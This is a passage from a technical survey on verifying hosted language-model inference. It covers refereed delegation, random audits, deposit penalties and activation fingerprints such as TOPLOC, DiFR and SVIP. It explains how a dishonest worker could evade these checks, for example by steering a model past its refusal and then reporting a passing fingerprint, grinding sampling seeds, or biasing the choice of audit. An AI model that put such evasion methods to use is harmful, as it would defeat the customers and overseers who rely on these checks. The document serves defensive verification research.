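Opinions differ on how much this attack matters. *how to prove false statements part 2* treats it as a warning that security proofs that model a hash function as perfectly random can inspire confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* praises the theory but expects no practical break, because the attack needs a "highly contrived" setting and dozens of earlier papers found similar odd cases.

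For inference, the sceptic currently has the stronger case. The attacker has to choose the program, but the verifier fixes most of it in advance, since a transformer's architecture is public and contains no hash function. The prover does choose the weights, and billions of secret weights give it a lot of freedom. However, it would have to find weights that make the model's layers compute the hash while the model still answers questions well enough to sell. Public weights would rule this out, and committing to the activations between layers would remove one of the three conditions for the attack.

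### Bugs in circuits and verifiers

Ordinary programming errors are a more immediate danger. If a developer forgets the inequality in the rescaling step, the prover can choose the quotient and therefore the activation. Honest proofs still pass, so normal testing doesn't reveal the omission. Verifiers have bugs too. A security audit found that one verifier computed its final challenge incorrectly, which would have let an attacker forge a proof for any public input. The developers have fixed the bug.

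Such a bug resembles a stolen attestation key, because whoever knows of it can produce valid evidence for computations that never took place. The bug is easier to repair, though, because the developers can release a corrected verifier, and an honest provider that has kept its transcripts can prove the old answers again.

*ArkLib*, a Lean library of machine-checked security proofs, responds to these risks and covers sumcheck among other protocols. FlashProve also has Lean proofs of its protocol's soundness and zero-knowledge properties, partly because Claude helped write the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Its slow reference verifier, also written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof.

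That agreement is encouraging, but tests can miss the unusual input an attacker would look for, so a cautious verifier would run the slow version on answers that matter. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and somebody still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended guarantee. The prover has not been formally verified. This is less worrying for integrity, since a faulty prover can't get a false statement past a correct verifier, but a mistake in its masking could leak the weights.

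## Redundant computation, disputes and random audits

Even with the fastest current system, proving an answer cryptographically takes dozens of times as much computation as producing it. Giving the same prompt to a second worker at most doubles the work, and adds less if the second worker only runs a prefill over the finished transcript. The verifier then compares the two sets of activations, or hashes of them. The conclusions it can draw depend on how many workers are honest.

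### How many honest workers it takes

If two workers process the same request and one of them is honest, tampering by the other makes their results differ. The verifier can't tell from this which result is correct, but with more workers it can take a majority vote. If up to $f$ workers are dishonest, $2f+1$ workers are enough, because at least $f+1$ of them are honest and outvote the rest. This assumes that a trusted party, such as the customer, collects and compares the results. If the workers have to reach agreement among themselves, $3f+1$ are generally needed, because a dishonest worker can send different results to different workers.

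In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) described a protocol for refereed delegation that needs only one honest worker, however many others are dishonest. When two workers disagree, they must narrow the dispute to a single step, which a referee then carries out. The customer can be the referee, since one step takes little computing. The protocol relies only on a collision-resistant hash function, and the researchers tested a prototype for Windows programs on commercial clouds.

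| Scheme | Workers | Honest workers needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 | Reveals a difference, but not who is wrong |
| Majority vote, trusted party compares | $2f+1$ | $f+1$ | Correct result |
| Agreement among the workers | $3f+1$ | $2f+1$ | Correct result |
| Refereed delegation | 2 or more | 1 | Correct result |

The difference between needing a majority and needing one honest worker can be large. Suppose there are ten workers and each is dishonest with probability one half, independently of the others. Honest workers are in the majority only 38% of the time, but at least one is honest with probability

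$$1-0.5^{10}\approx 99.9\%.$$

Refereed delegation fails if none of the workers is honest. If they all return the same wrong result, no dispute starts. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that if the results differ, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts a wrong result.

In a pipeline, the point at which outputs are compared also matters. Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, the verifier assigns three workers to each, and each worker is dishonest with probability 5%. If the workers form three complete pipelines, each pipeline is free of dishonest workers 60% of the time, and at least two of the three are 65% of the time. If instead the three workers at each stage vote before the next stage starts, all ten votes have an honest majority 93% of the time. Both arrangements use 30 workers, but voting at every stage delays every token.

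Voting is simplest when honest workers produce bit-identical results. If results only have to match within a tolerance, worker A can match B and B can match C even though A and C are too far apart, so it may be unclear which workers form the majority.

### Copies that fail together

The 99.9% figure holds only if workers turn dishonest independently, and often they don't. In a volunteer network, one person can register ten machines under ten names and have all of them return the same steered activations. The verifier can assign workers at random and hide from each who else has the request, but an operator with 30% of the machines would still receive both copies of a two-worker request 9% of the time, and all three copies of a three-worker request 2.7% of the time. Workers should also commit to their results before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise a lazy worker can copy the first answer that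 arrives, and matching answers would no longer show that both workers did the computation.

Shared software is harder to deal with, because the workers can all be honest and still return the same wrong result. If there is a 2% chance that a popular inference library contains malicious code, there is a 2% chance that every worker running it fails in the same way. Adding a hundred more workers with the same library doesn't help, because only workers with different software would reveal the problem.

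Different software and hardware round differently, so honest results can differ. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by requiring every checker to use the same software container, GPU type and driver version as the original worker. Honest results then match exactly, but the checkers also reproduce anything a supplier has hidden in the container. Arun and colleagues add that workers who rent from the same data centre may share its faults.

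Replication is more dependable against faulty processors, because two separate machines are unlikely to make the same random error on the same request. Comparing results from just two workers therefore catches most silent data corruption.

### From a disagreement to one operation

*Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates a dispute with a four-step computation, $f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(x))))$. Two parties report the same results for the first two steps but different results for the third. The referee then only has to compute $f_3$ on the agreed result of the second step. It can ignore the fourth step, where each party started from a different input.

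A language model has far more steps. With 80 layers, 12 operations in each and a text of 1,000 tokens, there are

$$80\times 12\times 1{,}000 = 960{,}000.$$

Checking every one would mean running the whole model, but the referee can find the first disagreement with a binary search, also called bisection. One way to do this uses the Merkle trees in which workers commit to their activations:

1. Each worker hashes the output of every step in an agreed order, builds a tree over the hashes and sends the root to the referee. The random strings that normally keep commitments from leaking information have to be the same for both workers, because otherwise even identical activations would have different hashes.
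2. If the roots differ, the referee asks each worker for the two hashes just below its root and checks that they combine to give that root. The left hash covers the earlier steps and the right hash the later ones.
3. If the left hashes differ, the first disagreement lies among the earlier steps. If they match, it lies among the later ones. The referee continues in that half.
4. One step remains after 20 rounds, because 960,000 is between $2^{19}$ and $2^{20}$. Suppose it is the step at which layer 40 multiplies the activation of token 500 by a weight matrix. Every earlier output matches, so the workers agree on the activation that went in.
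5. A worker sends that activation and the weight matrix, with paths that link them to the tree and to the published commitment to the model. The referee does the multiplication, hashes the result and compares it with what each worker had committed to.

If the matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, the referee performs 67 million multiplications. A model of this size needs roughly 70 billion per token, or 70 trillion for the whole text, so the referee does about a millionth of the work. Each worker sends only 1.3 kilobytes of hashes during the search. The weight matrix is much larger, at 134 megabytes in a 16-bit format, but the workers could split the multiplication into smaller steps and continue the search.

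The referee also has to set deadlines, because a dishonest worker could otherwise stop answering when the search got close. If the recomputed result matches neither worker's, both are wrong and the customer needs a third worker. In the variant in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), only the worker reveals intermediate states, and the challenger, who has also done the computation, says which half contains the error.

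### Disputes about neural networks

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) uses a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, as the referee. Ethereum limits the computation in each block of transactions, and multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 integer matrices would exceed that limit. *opML* therefore continues the search down to a single processor instruction.

The system compiled the model twice, once for fast normal use and once for a simple virtual processor that the smart contract could emulate. The virtual processor could not use a GPU or more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so the search first located the disputed operation in the model's computation graph, using ordinary hardware for the calculations. Only then did it go through the instructions of that operation. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters ran on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. To produce bit-for-bit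 identical results on every machine, the system used fixed-point numbers, which can reduce accuracy, or did floating-point arithmetic in software.

Systems like this are called optimistic because they accept a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. Usually nobody does, and the model's owner pays for one run and no proof. According to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), the period is typically seven days, and a dispute can expose the user's prompt and the activations. A week's wait may be acceptable for settling a bet, but a chatbot user or a software agent will have acted on the answer long before the week is over.

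Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, designed Verde for referees that can run one full operation of a neural network. In the disputed part of the computation, each worker sends a hash for every operation. Each hash covers the type of operation, its place in the model and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks at the first operation for which the hashes differ:

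- If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the agreed model.
- If they disagree about an input, it looks up the earlier operation that produced that input. Both workers have already given the same record of that operation, so the record settles the matter.
- If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

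Verde includes a library, RepOps, that produces bitwise identical results on different GPUs. It lets the GPU compute the entries of a matrix product in any order but adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed order. Inference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer than with the standard routines on an A100, and 218% longer on the smaller T4. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger A100, it took 98% longer.

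These figures understate the overhead for a commercial service because they compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit inference. Most services use 16-bit or smaller numbers, which GPUs process much faster. RepOps also supported only one GPU per worker, which rules out the largest models.

Arun and colleagues estimated that two workers running RepOps would together take less than ten times the computation of a single ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. FlashProve has since reduced the figure for proofs to between 70 and 95 times for one large model. Refereed delegation still takes less computation, but its advantage is now much smaller, and a proof doesn't need an honest second worker.

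### Disputes with a tolerance

TAO, the protocol by Yao and colleagues, lets workers use different GPUs and accepts small differences between their results. It sets a separate limit for each operation because limits based on how errors spread through the whole model would be far too loose for a deep network.

The two theoretical limits, one for the worst case and one for random errors, build on the size of a single rounding error, at most $u=2^{-24}$ of the result in 32-bit arithmetic. For a sum of $n$ terms, the worst-case limit is about $(n-1)u$ times the sum of the terms' sizes. Random errors stay below about

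$$4u\sqrt{n-1}$$

times that sum with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms, the two limits are 0.024% and 0.0015%. Operations such as softmax consist of several smaller steps, so the protocol adds each step's own rounding error to what it inherits from the steps before.

Yao and colleagues obtained the much tighter measured limits by running each model on 50 inputs and comparing the results of every operation across four types of GPU.

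A challenger who recomputes an answer and finds differences above the measured limits can start a dispute. In each round, the worker divides the disputed part of the model into pieces, and the challenger picks the first piece whose output differs by more than its limit. With two pieces per round, a dispute over one forward pass of Qwen3-8B takes 13 rounds. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 pieces. In their test on BERT-large, a smaller language model, this reduced the rounds from about 11 to between three and four.

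Once a single operation remains in dispute, the worker loses if its result exceeds the theoretical limit. If the result exceeds only the measured limit, committee members recompute the operation and vote. TAO's stricter test therefore needs an honest majority on the committee, while Verde needs only one honest worker.

Normal operation took 0.3% longer than standard 32-bit inference. A dispute over Qwen3-8B requires the challenger to do between half and one forward pass of computation, in addition to the run that revealed the difference.

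Yao and colleagues tested the limits by simulating an attacker who knows the model, the input and the limits. The attacker changes the activations at many operations at once, using gradients (which measure how each change affects the scores) to push the model towards a chosen token or class without exceeding any limit.

| Limit on each operation | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
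| Measured, also when doubled or tripled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, random errors | 0.6–2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 6.4–12.6% | 14.6–58.6% | 0% |

*Share of attacks that produced the target, as measured by Yao and colleagues. The ranges cover five groups of targets, from those the model found most plausible to the least.*

The zeros in the first row are encouraging, but the attacker's task was difficult because the targets were random tokens whose scores started roughly 18 to 26 points behind the leader's. A gap of 18 points makes a token about 66 million times less likely than the leader. The failed attacks on Qwen3-8B still closed the gap by about 0.8 points on average, and by more than 2 points when the limits were tripled.

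An attacker who only wants the second-best token can shift the scores much less at positions where the two best are nearly equal. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the two were less than 0.1 apart at roughly 1% of positions. If similar shifts are possible there, an attacker could choose between near-equal tokens without exceeding any limit. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for near-ties, such as letting a hash of public data pick the token. That would take the choice away from the attacker, as long as the rule counts wide enough gaps as ties.

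Their results also apply only to 32-bit arithmetic. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to activations that alter a model's output and compared them with honest rounding differences. In BF16, the changes were often no larger than the rounding differences, so no tolerance could separate the two without many false alarms. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and every successful attack could be distinguished from them. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checks with a tolerance. The two studies agree on 32-bit arithmetic, but most services run in BF16 or smaller formats, where TAO's zeros may not hold.

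Jin and colleagues note that finding such a change is hard in practice, because the attacker has to run an optimisation for each input while the customer waits. They don't rely on this for security. An attacker who can guess the prompt, for example because a software agent sends the same one every morning, can run the optimisation in advance.

### What random audits catch

Someone has to recompute a response before there can be a dispute, and recomputing all of them doubles the work. An auditor can instead check a random share $q$. If each audit reliably recognises tampering, the probability of catching at least one of $t$ tampered responses is

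$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

An auditor who checks a random 1% of responses has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 tampered responses, but only a 1% chance of catching a single targeted one. An attacker who keeps tampering gets 99 responses through on average before being caught. Random audits are therefore a good way to expose an operator who routinely serves a cheaper model, but they do little to protect any particular answer.

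The number of audits needed depends on the share of responses that the worker tampers with, not on the size of the service. If it tampers with one response in ten, 29 audits catch it with 95% probability, whether the service answers a thousand requests a day or a billion. If it tampers with one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000. Imperfect tests need more audits too. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a test that recognises only 1% of bad responses but never raises a false alarm. Against a worker that cheats on a tenth of its responses, the required number is

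$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times 0.01)}\approx 3{,}000.$$

Auditors can also save work by checking only part of each response. In the scheme by Jin and colleagues, the provider commits to the activations between blocks of layers. The client later picks a block, and a TEE on the provider's side recomputes it from the recorded input. The TEE doesn't have to hold the whole model, and the client never sees the weights.

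If an attacker has tampered with $k$ blocks and the client checks a share $\pi$ of all blocks, the probability of detection is about $1-(1-\pi)^k$. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 1% of 1,000 blocks catches an attacker who tampered with 100 of them about 65% of the time. Attackers are therefore harder to catch if they tamper with fewer blocks, and adding a steering vector requires tampering with only one. If the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B are split into eight blocks of four, checking one block at random has a one in eight chance of finding the steering vector. A client that does this for 1% of responses has a 95% chance of detecting the attack after about 2,400 tampered responses. If it checked all eight blocks in those audits, it would reach 95% after about 300.

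The worker must not be able to predict or influence which responses and blocks the auditor picks. If the selection comes from a hash of the worker's own commitment, the worker can keep changing a random string in the commitment until the selection misses the tampered part. At an audit rate of 1%, the first string usually works. The auditor should therefore make the random selection itself, after the worker has committed. Jin and colleagues also advise against auditing while a long job is still running, because the worker can learn from the pattern of checks.

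If an audit finds something suspicious, the whole response may need to be checked, which is possible only if the worker has kept its records. *Seal, Then Sample* supports expanding an audit from a few layers to all of them, but its prototype does not specify how long the worker must keep the data or set a deadline for handing them over.

In EigenAI, Alves and colleagues combine light audits with full challenges. The worker publishes an encrypted, signed record of each request and response. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen checkers recompute the response, but they can't impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee decrypts the record inside TEEs, recomputes the response and votes on whether it matches byte for byte. The worker keeps its deposit only if at least two-thirds of the committee confirm the match. One honest checker is enough to detect a wrong response, but slightly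 more than a third of the committee can get an honest worker punished by refusing to confirm a match.

### When penalties deter

An audit doesn't have to catch every wrong response if the penalty is high enough. Let $g$ be what a worker gains by cheating once and $P$ the penalty if an audit catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$qP\ge g.$$

Suppose a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per response. With an audit rate of 1%, a penalty of 10 cents removes the incentive to use it. Many blockchain networks take the penalty from each worker's deposit, or stake.

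Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that this condition can be too weak when a worker answers many requests with the same deposit. Networks usually take only part of the deposit for each offence. If a worker deposits $100 and loses 20% of what remains each time, the first three penalties are $20, $16 and $12.80. The gain from cheating stays the same, so a penalty that was just high enough at the start soon becomes too low.

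If the network takes a share $\alpha$ of the remaining deposit $S$ for each offence, the initial deposit has to satisfy at least

$$q\alpha S\ge g\left(1+\frac{\delta q\alpha}{1-\delta}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is how much the worker values the next round, which depends mainly on how likely the worker is to stay in the network. With $q=1\%$ and $\alpha=20\%$, the deposit has to be 4% larger than the simple condition requires if $\delta=0.95$, and three times as large if $\delta=0.999$.

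Shang and colleagues estimate that cheating would raise a worker's earnings by 1.5% to 8% in three existing designs, including EigenAI and VeriLLM, although all three meet the simple condition. They assume values of $\delta$ from 0.92 to 0.98 per day. But they also estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a $\delta$ of about 0.985 to 0.995. These higher values would make the problem worse. Their remedy combines more frequent audits after suspicious results, higher penalties for workers with a bad record, and deposits that workers can withdraw only gradually. In simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

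Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would restore the simple condition, but it would also ruin an honest worker after one false alarm. Yao and colleagues include false alarms in their condition. If a cheating worker loses the penalty with probability $d$ and an honest one with probability $e$, then

$$P>\frac{g}{d-e}.$$

With a gain of a tenth of a cent and $d=5\%$, the penalty must exceed 2 cents if there are no false alarms and 2.5 cents if the false-alarm rate $e$ is 1%. As $e$ approaches $d$, the required penalty grows without limit.

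The people who check also need a reason to do so. If workers never cheat, checking is a waste of money, but if nobody checks, workers have a reason to cheat. Conway and colleagues show that in a simple model, workers end up cheating with probability

$$\frac{C}{R+L},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a check, $R$ the reward for exposing a wrong result and $L$ the checker's loss if it goes unnoticed. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and $R+L$ is $10, one answer in 10,000 is wrong.

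Their solution requires a checker to reply whenever a hash of the correct result and the checker's own address falls below a threshold. Only someone who has computed the result knows when a reply is due, and a checker who misses one pays a fine. In their example, this adds $0.002 to a request that costs $0.001 to compute. Every checker must also recompute every answer, which removes most of the savings from the optimistic approach.

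All these calculations assume that the attacker wants to earn money as a worker and has its own deposit at risk. This describes an operator who saves on hardware, but not an intruder on somebody else's machine, because the machine's owner pays the penalty. Honest operators also pay if a supplier has planted the malicious code. An attacker can also gain much more outside the network. If one altered answer makes a trading agent transfer $1 million, a 1% audit rate would require a $100 million penalty. Yao and colleagues assume that targeted tampering is unprofitable because preparing it costs more than the worker's fee, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who isn't seeking the fee.

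Against such attackers, only the probability of detection matters, so the customer should not rely on random audits for the responses that matter most. For example, an agent may make a thousand requests a day but use only five of the answers to make payments. It can have those five recomputed by workers with different owners and software before it pays, and leave the rest to random audits.

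## Compact fingerprints of activations

A verifier that recomputes an answer needs the worker's activations to compare with its own, but they are large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activations after the last layer alone take up 8 kilobytes per token. A hash would be short, but a single rounding difference changes it completely. An activation fingerprint is a short summary that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly. The worker sends it with the answer. The verifier runs the agreed model over the prompt and the returned tokens, computes the same summary, and accepts the answer if the two summaries are close enough.

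Checking a fingerprint takes less compute time than generating the answer again, because the verifier only has to run a prefill. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts prefill throughput at typically 3 to 10 times that of generation.

### TOPLOC: the largest entries

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds the fingerprint from the largest entries of the last layer's activations. Small entries often result from large numbers cancelling, so rounding affects them more. In 2,000 test queries, 99.5% of the 128 largest entries had the same exponent (the power of two in a floating-point number) in generation and prefill, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 entries.

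1. For every 32 new tokens, the worker picks the 128 largest entries and notes their positions and values.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, in whole-number arithmetic with a modulus, and sends the coefficients.
3. The verifier runs the prefill, finds its own 128 largest entries and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to read off the worker's values.
4. It counts the entries whose exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas, the digits that follow. In BF16 it rejects if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median.

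The polynomial saves space. Suppose the three largest entries are at positions 1, 2 and 4 and have the values 5, 3 and 8. Modulo 11, the polynomial

$$P(x)=7x^2+10x+10$$

passes through all three points, so the worker sends only 7, 10 and 10 and leaves out the positions. If the verifier has position 3 on its list instead of 4, it reads $P(3)=4$, an arbitrary number that will usually count as a mismatch. Sending positions and values directly would take 6 bytes per entry, while a coefficient takes 2. The whole fingerprint is 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

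Ong and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters on different GPUs and attention kernels, generating 512 new tokens for each of 400 prompts. They then added a 70-billion-parameter Llama to the set and either switched models or inserted extra instructions into the prompts.

| Difference between worker and verifier | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
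| Attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Another model | At least 125 |

*Worst cases measured by Ong and colleagues. The limit is 38.*

A verifier using 32-bit arithmetic also caught every worker that used BF16. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the limits after looking at these measurements, so the figure doesn't come from an independent test. The gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the exact limit hardly matters for such coarse changes, but it shrinks for finer ones. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. They did not test compressed key-value caches, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. They also warn that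 a malicious customer might search for numerically unstable prompts that make an honest worker fail verification.

The method is light for the worker, at 0.26 milliseconds per token for Llama 2 13B. Validation took 81 milliseconds in the same comparison.

### Activation-DiFR: random projections

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compress the whole activation instead of selecting entries. The worker and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which has $k$ perpendicular rows of length 1. The worker sends $f=Pa$ for its activation $a$. The verifier computes $\hat f=P\hat a$ from its own activation $\hat a$ and measures the distance between the two. If the activations have $D$ entries, then on average

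$$\lVert P(a-\hat a)\rVert^2=\frac{k}{D}\,\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2.$$

With $k=8$ and $D=4{,}096$, a difference of length 1 shrinks to about 0.04, and a difference twice as long shrinks to about twice that. A single token gives a noisy estimate when $k$ is small, so the verifier averages over several tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations per model. They measured how well the method separates honest batches of tokens from bad ones when false alarms stay below 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For models with 4-bit weights, batches of two tokens were enough to score above 0.999. An 8-bit key-value cache is a subtler change, and detecting it took about 4 tokens for Llama and up to 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

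| Model | Worker's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

*Bytes per token needed to detect an 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999, as measured by Karvonen and colleagues. The verifier used an H200.*

Random projections need less data than TOPLOC in every row, but the hardware affects fingerprint size more than the choice of method does. When the worker had an A100 and the verifier an H200, the fingerprint for the same model had to be about 26 times as large.

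The worker knows $P$, unlike the secret vector in Freivalds' test, so it can add any vector $\delta$ with $P\delta=0$ to its last activation without changing the fingerprint. With $k=8$, this leaves 4,088 of 4,096 dimensions free.

### SVIP: an early secret-based check

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let the customer verify the worker's computation without running the large model. A marketplace trains several small networks in advance. The worker runs one of them over the prompt's last-layer activations and returns a vector of about 4 kilobytes. The customer feeds this vector to a second network, which predicts a label. A third network computes the correct label from the prompt and a 48-bit secret. The marketplace trains the predictor only on activations from the agreed model, so the two labels should be close only if the worker used that model.

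The labels must depend on the secret as well as the prompt. When they depended on the prompt alone, a worker could search directly for a vector that produced the right label. This search succeeded 99.9% of the time without any language model. In the full protocol, the worker receives only an encoded version of the secret.

Sun and colleagues tested five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters against six smaller substitutes, with 10,000 prompts and 30 secrets per prompt. The check wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest responses and accepted at most 2.4% of responses from substitutes. Over 30 independent queries, both error rates would fall below one in 100,000. Checking took less than a hundredth of a second.

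A worker can still learn to imitate the right vectors. After seeing 400 to 800 prompts under one secret, a worker could train an adapter that made a small model pass about half the time, so the marketplace has to change secrets every few hundred prompts. The marketplace also has to retrain the networks after about 200,000 secrets. Ong and colleagues object that this requires a trusted third party, and that a worker can obtain secrets by signing up as a customer. The protocol covers only the prompt, so a worker that starts steering after the prompt leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

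### A fingerprint that matches a steered answer

The main tests of these three methods covered changed models, prompts, number formats and sampling settings, but not steering vectors. The closest evidence comes from Baser and colleagues, who report that their commitment scheme is up to 48% more robust to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a GPU for verification. Strong steering would probably change an honestly reported fingerprint, since a short instruction about tacos changed more than half of TOPLOC's exponents. A fingerprint of the last layer can't reveal a change in an early layer that later layers cancel out, though such a change wouldn't affect the answer.

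An attacker can steer the model and still report a fingerprint that passes verification. Suppose a customer asks for something the agreed model would refuse. The worker adds a steering vector at layer 10, and the model complies. The worker then removes the vector, runs the honest model over the prompt and the harmful answer in one prefill, and sends the fingerprint of that second run. The verifier repeats this computation and gets the same fingerprint, apart from rounding, because the honest model has well-defined activations for any text, even one typed by hand. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such fingerprints prove reconstructability, not that the model generated the text.

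Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect an operator who generates text with a small model and then runs the correct model's prefill over it. They argue that this saves little money because the operator must still run the correct model. That is too optimistic, because prefill is much faster than generation. If the small model generates the text at a tenth of the normal cost and the honest prefill adds another tenth to a third, the operator still saves more than half. An attacker who wants to change the answer doesn't care about the savings, and the prefill requires little extra work.

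Steering only the last activation is easier still, because the worker doesn't have to run anything twice. It computes the fingerprint first, then adds the vector and chooses a token from the altered scores.

Unlike SVIP, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* requires the worker to commit before the verifier's query, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the scheme's tests, every dishonest strategy that passed the check had to run the agreed model at close to the normal speed. An attacker who steers the model can do that, because the agreed model is already on the machine.

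A pipeline offers better protection if its workers belong to different operators. In *VeriLLM*, workers sign every handover, and verifiers later recompute each group of layers by prefill. A worker in the middle can't send an altered vector onward while signing an honest one, because the next worker would notice the mismatch, so it has to put the altered vector on record. This protection fails if one operator controls all the stages. *VeriLLM* also sends verification jobs through the same interface as ordinary requests, so a worker can't behave well only when it is being checked.

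Anyone who relies on fingerprints from a single worker also has to test whether the tokens are plausible samples from the honest model, because the fingerprints can match even when the tokens were chosen wrongly. This can happen by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A fingerprint computed before the faulty step would still have matched.

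### Token-DiFR: replaying the random choice

A verifier who knows the seed of the worker's random numbers can repeat the choice of each token. Many servers, including vLLM, use the Gumbel-max method. For each token $i$ with score $\ell_i$, the server draws a random number $g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$, where $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the highest

$$z_i=\ell_i+T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature. This selects each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. Token-DiFR, the second method by Karvonen and colleagues, recomputes the $z_i$ and measures how far the returned token falls short of the winner.

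Suppose the honest model is about to refuse a request and the temperature is 1:

| Next word | Score | Random number | Sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| won't | 8.2 | 1.1 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| can | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The verifier expects "cannot". Rounding could explain why the worker returned "won't" instead, but not "can". Running the honest model afterwards doesn't help the attacker, because the shortfall depends on the honest model's scores for the word the worker returned.

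This test is much stricter than checking whether a token was reasonably likely. If every token matches, the customer has received the text the honest model would have produced, whatever happened inside the worker. In the experiments, honest machines agreed on over 98% of tokens, and where they disagreed there were usually only two or three candidates.

The worker must not choose the seed. In the example, "can" has a probability of about one in 2,600, so a worker that tries a few thousand seeds will probably find one that selects "can". Trying seeds is quick because the worker can reuse the same scores. The customer should supply the seed, or the parties should fix it before the worker sees the prompt.

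Token-DiFR needs no extra data from the worker, but it needs more tokens than an activation fingerprint because most tokens are identical even when the configuration is slightly wrong. It detected 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens, while detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the baseline included honest results from several GPU types, the standard version could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

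Without a shared seed, a verifier can compute the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the honest model gives to the returned tokens. Detecting changes such as quantisation this way takes 5 to 10 times as many samples as with a shared seed, and a dishonest worker can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature of a quantised Llama until its average cross-entropy matched the honest model's, and detection fell almost to chance, though Token-DiFR still worked. At temperature zero, the verifier doesn't need a seed because it only has to check that the worker chose the top-scoring token each time. But a worker could run the right model for temperature-zero requests and a different one for the rest.

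### One bad token among hundreds

Averages suit a cheaper model, which shifts many tokens slightly. A steering attack may need only one decisive word, after which the honest model continues the text much as the steered one would. If that word has a probability of one in 10,000 and the answer has 300 tokens, it raises the average cross-entropy by only

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{300}\approx 0.03.$$

Karvonen and colleagues' standard score also caps large shortfalls, which reduces the influence of such a word. They simulated a related fault, in which the server ignored the scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama with modest numbers of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average did not detect the top-2 version, but scores that emphasise rare, large shortfalls did. A cap at the 99.999th percentile of honest scores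 worked better for such faults than one at the 99.9th.

Another version of the score puts more weight on large shortfalls. It assumes that rounding adds normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$ to the scores and computes

$$\ln\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

for a shortfall of $\Delta$. If $\sigma=0.1$, the words in the example score −0.69, −1.43 and about −875. Rinberg and colleagues use such scores to sort individual tokens. A token with a good score is safe. One with a poor score is suspicious if the honest model still ranks it near the top, and dangerous if it doesn't.

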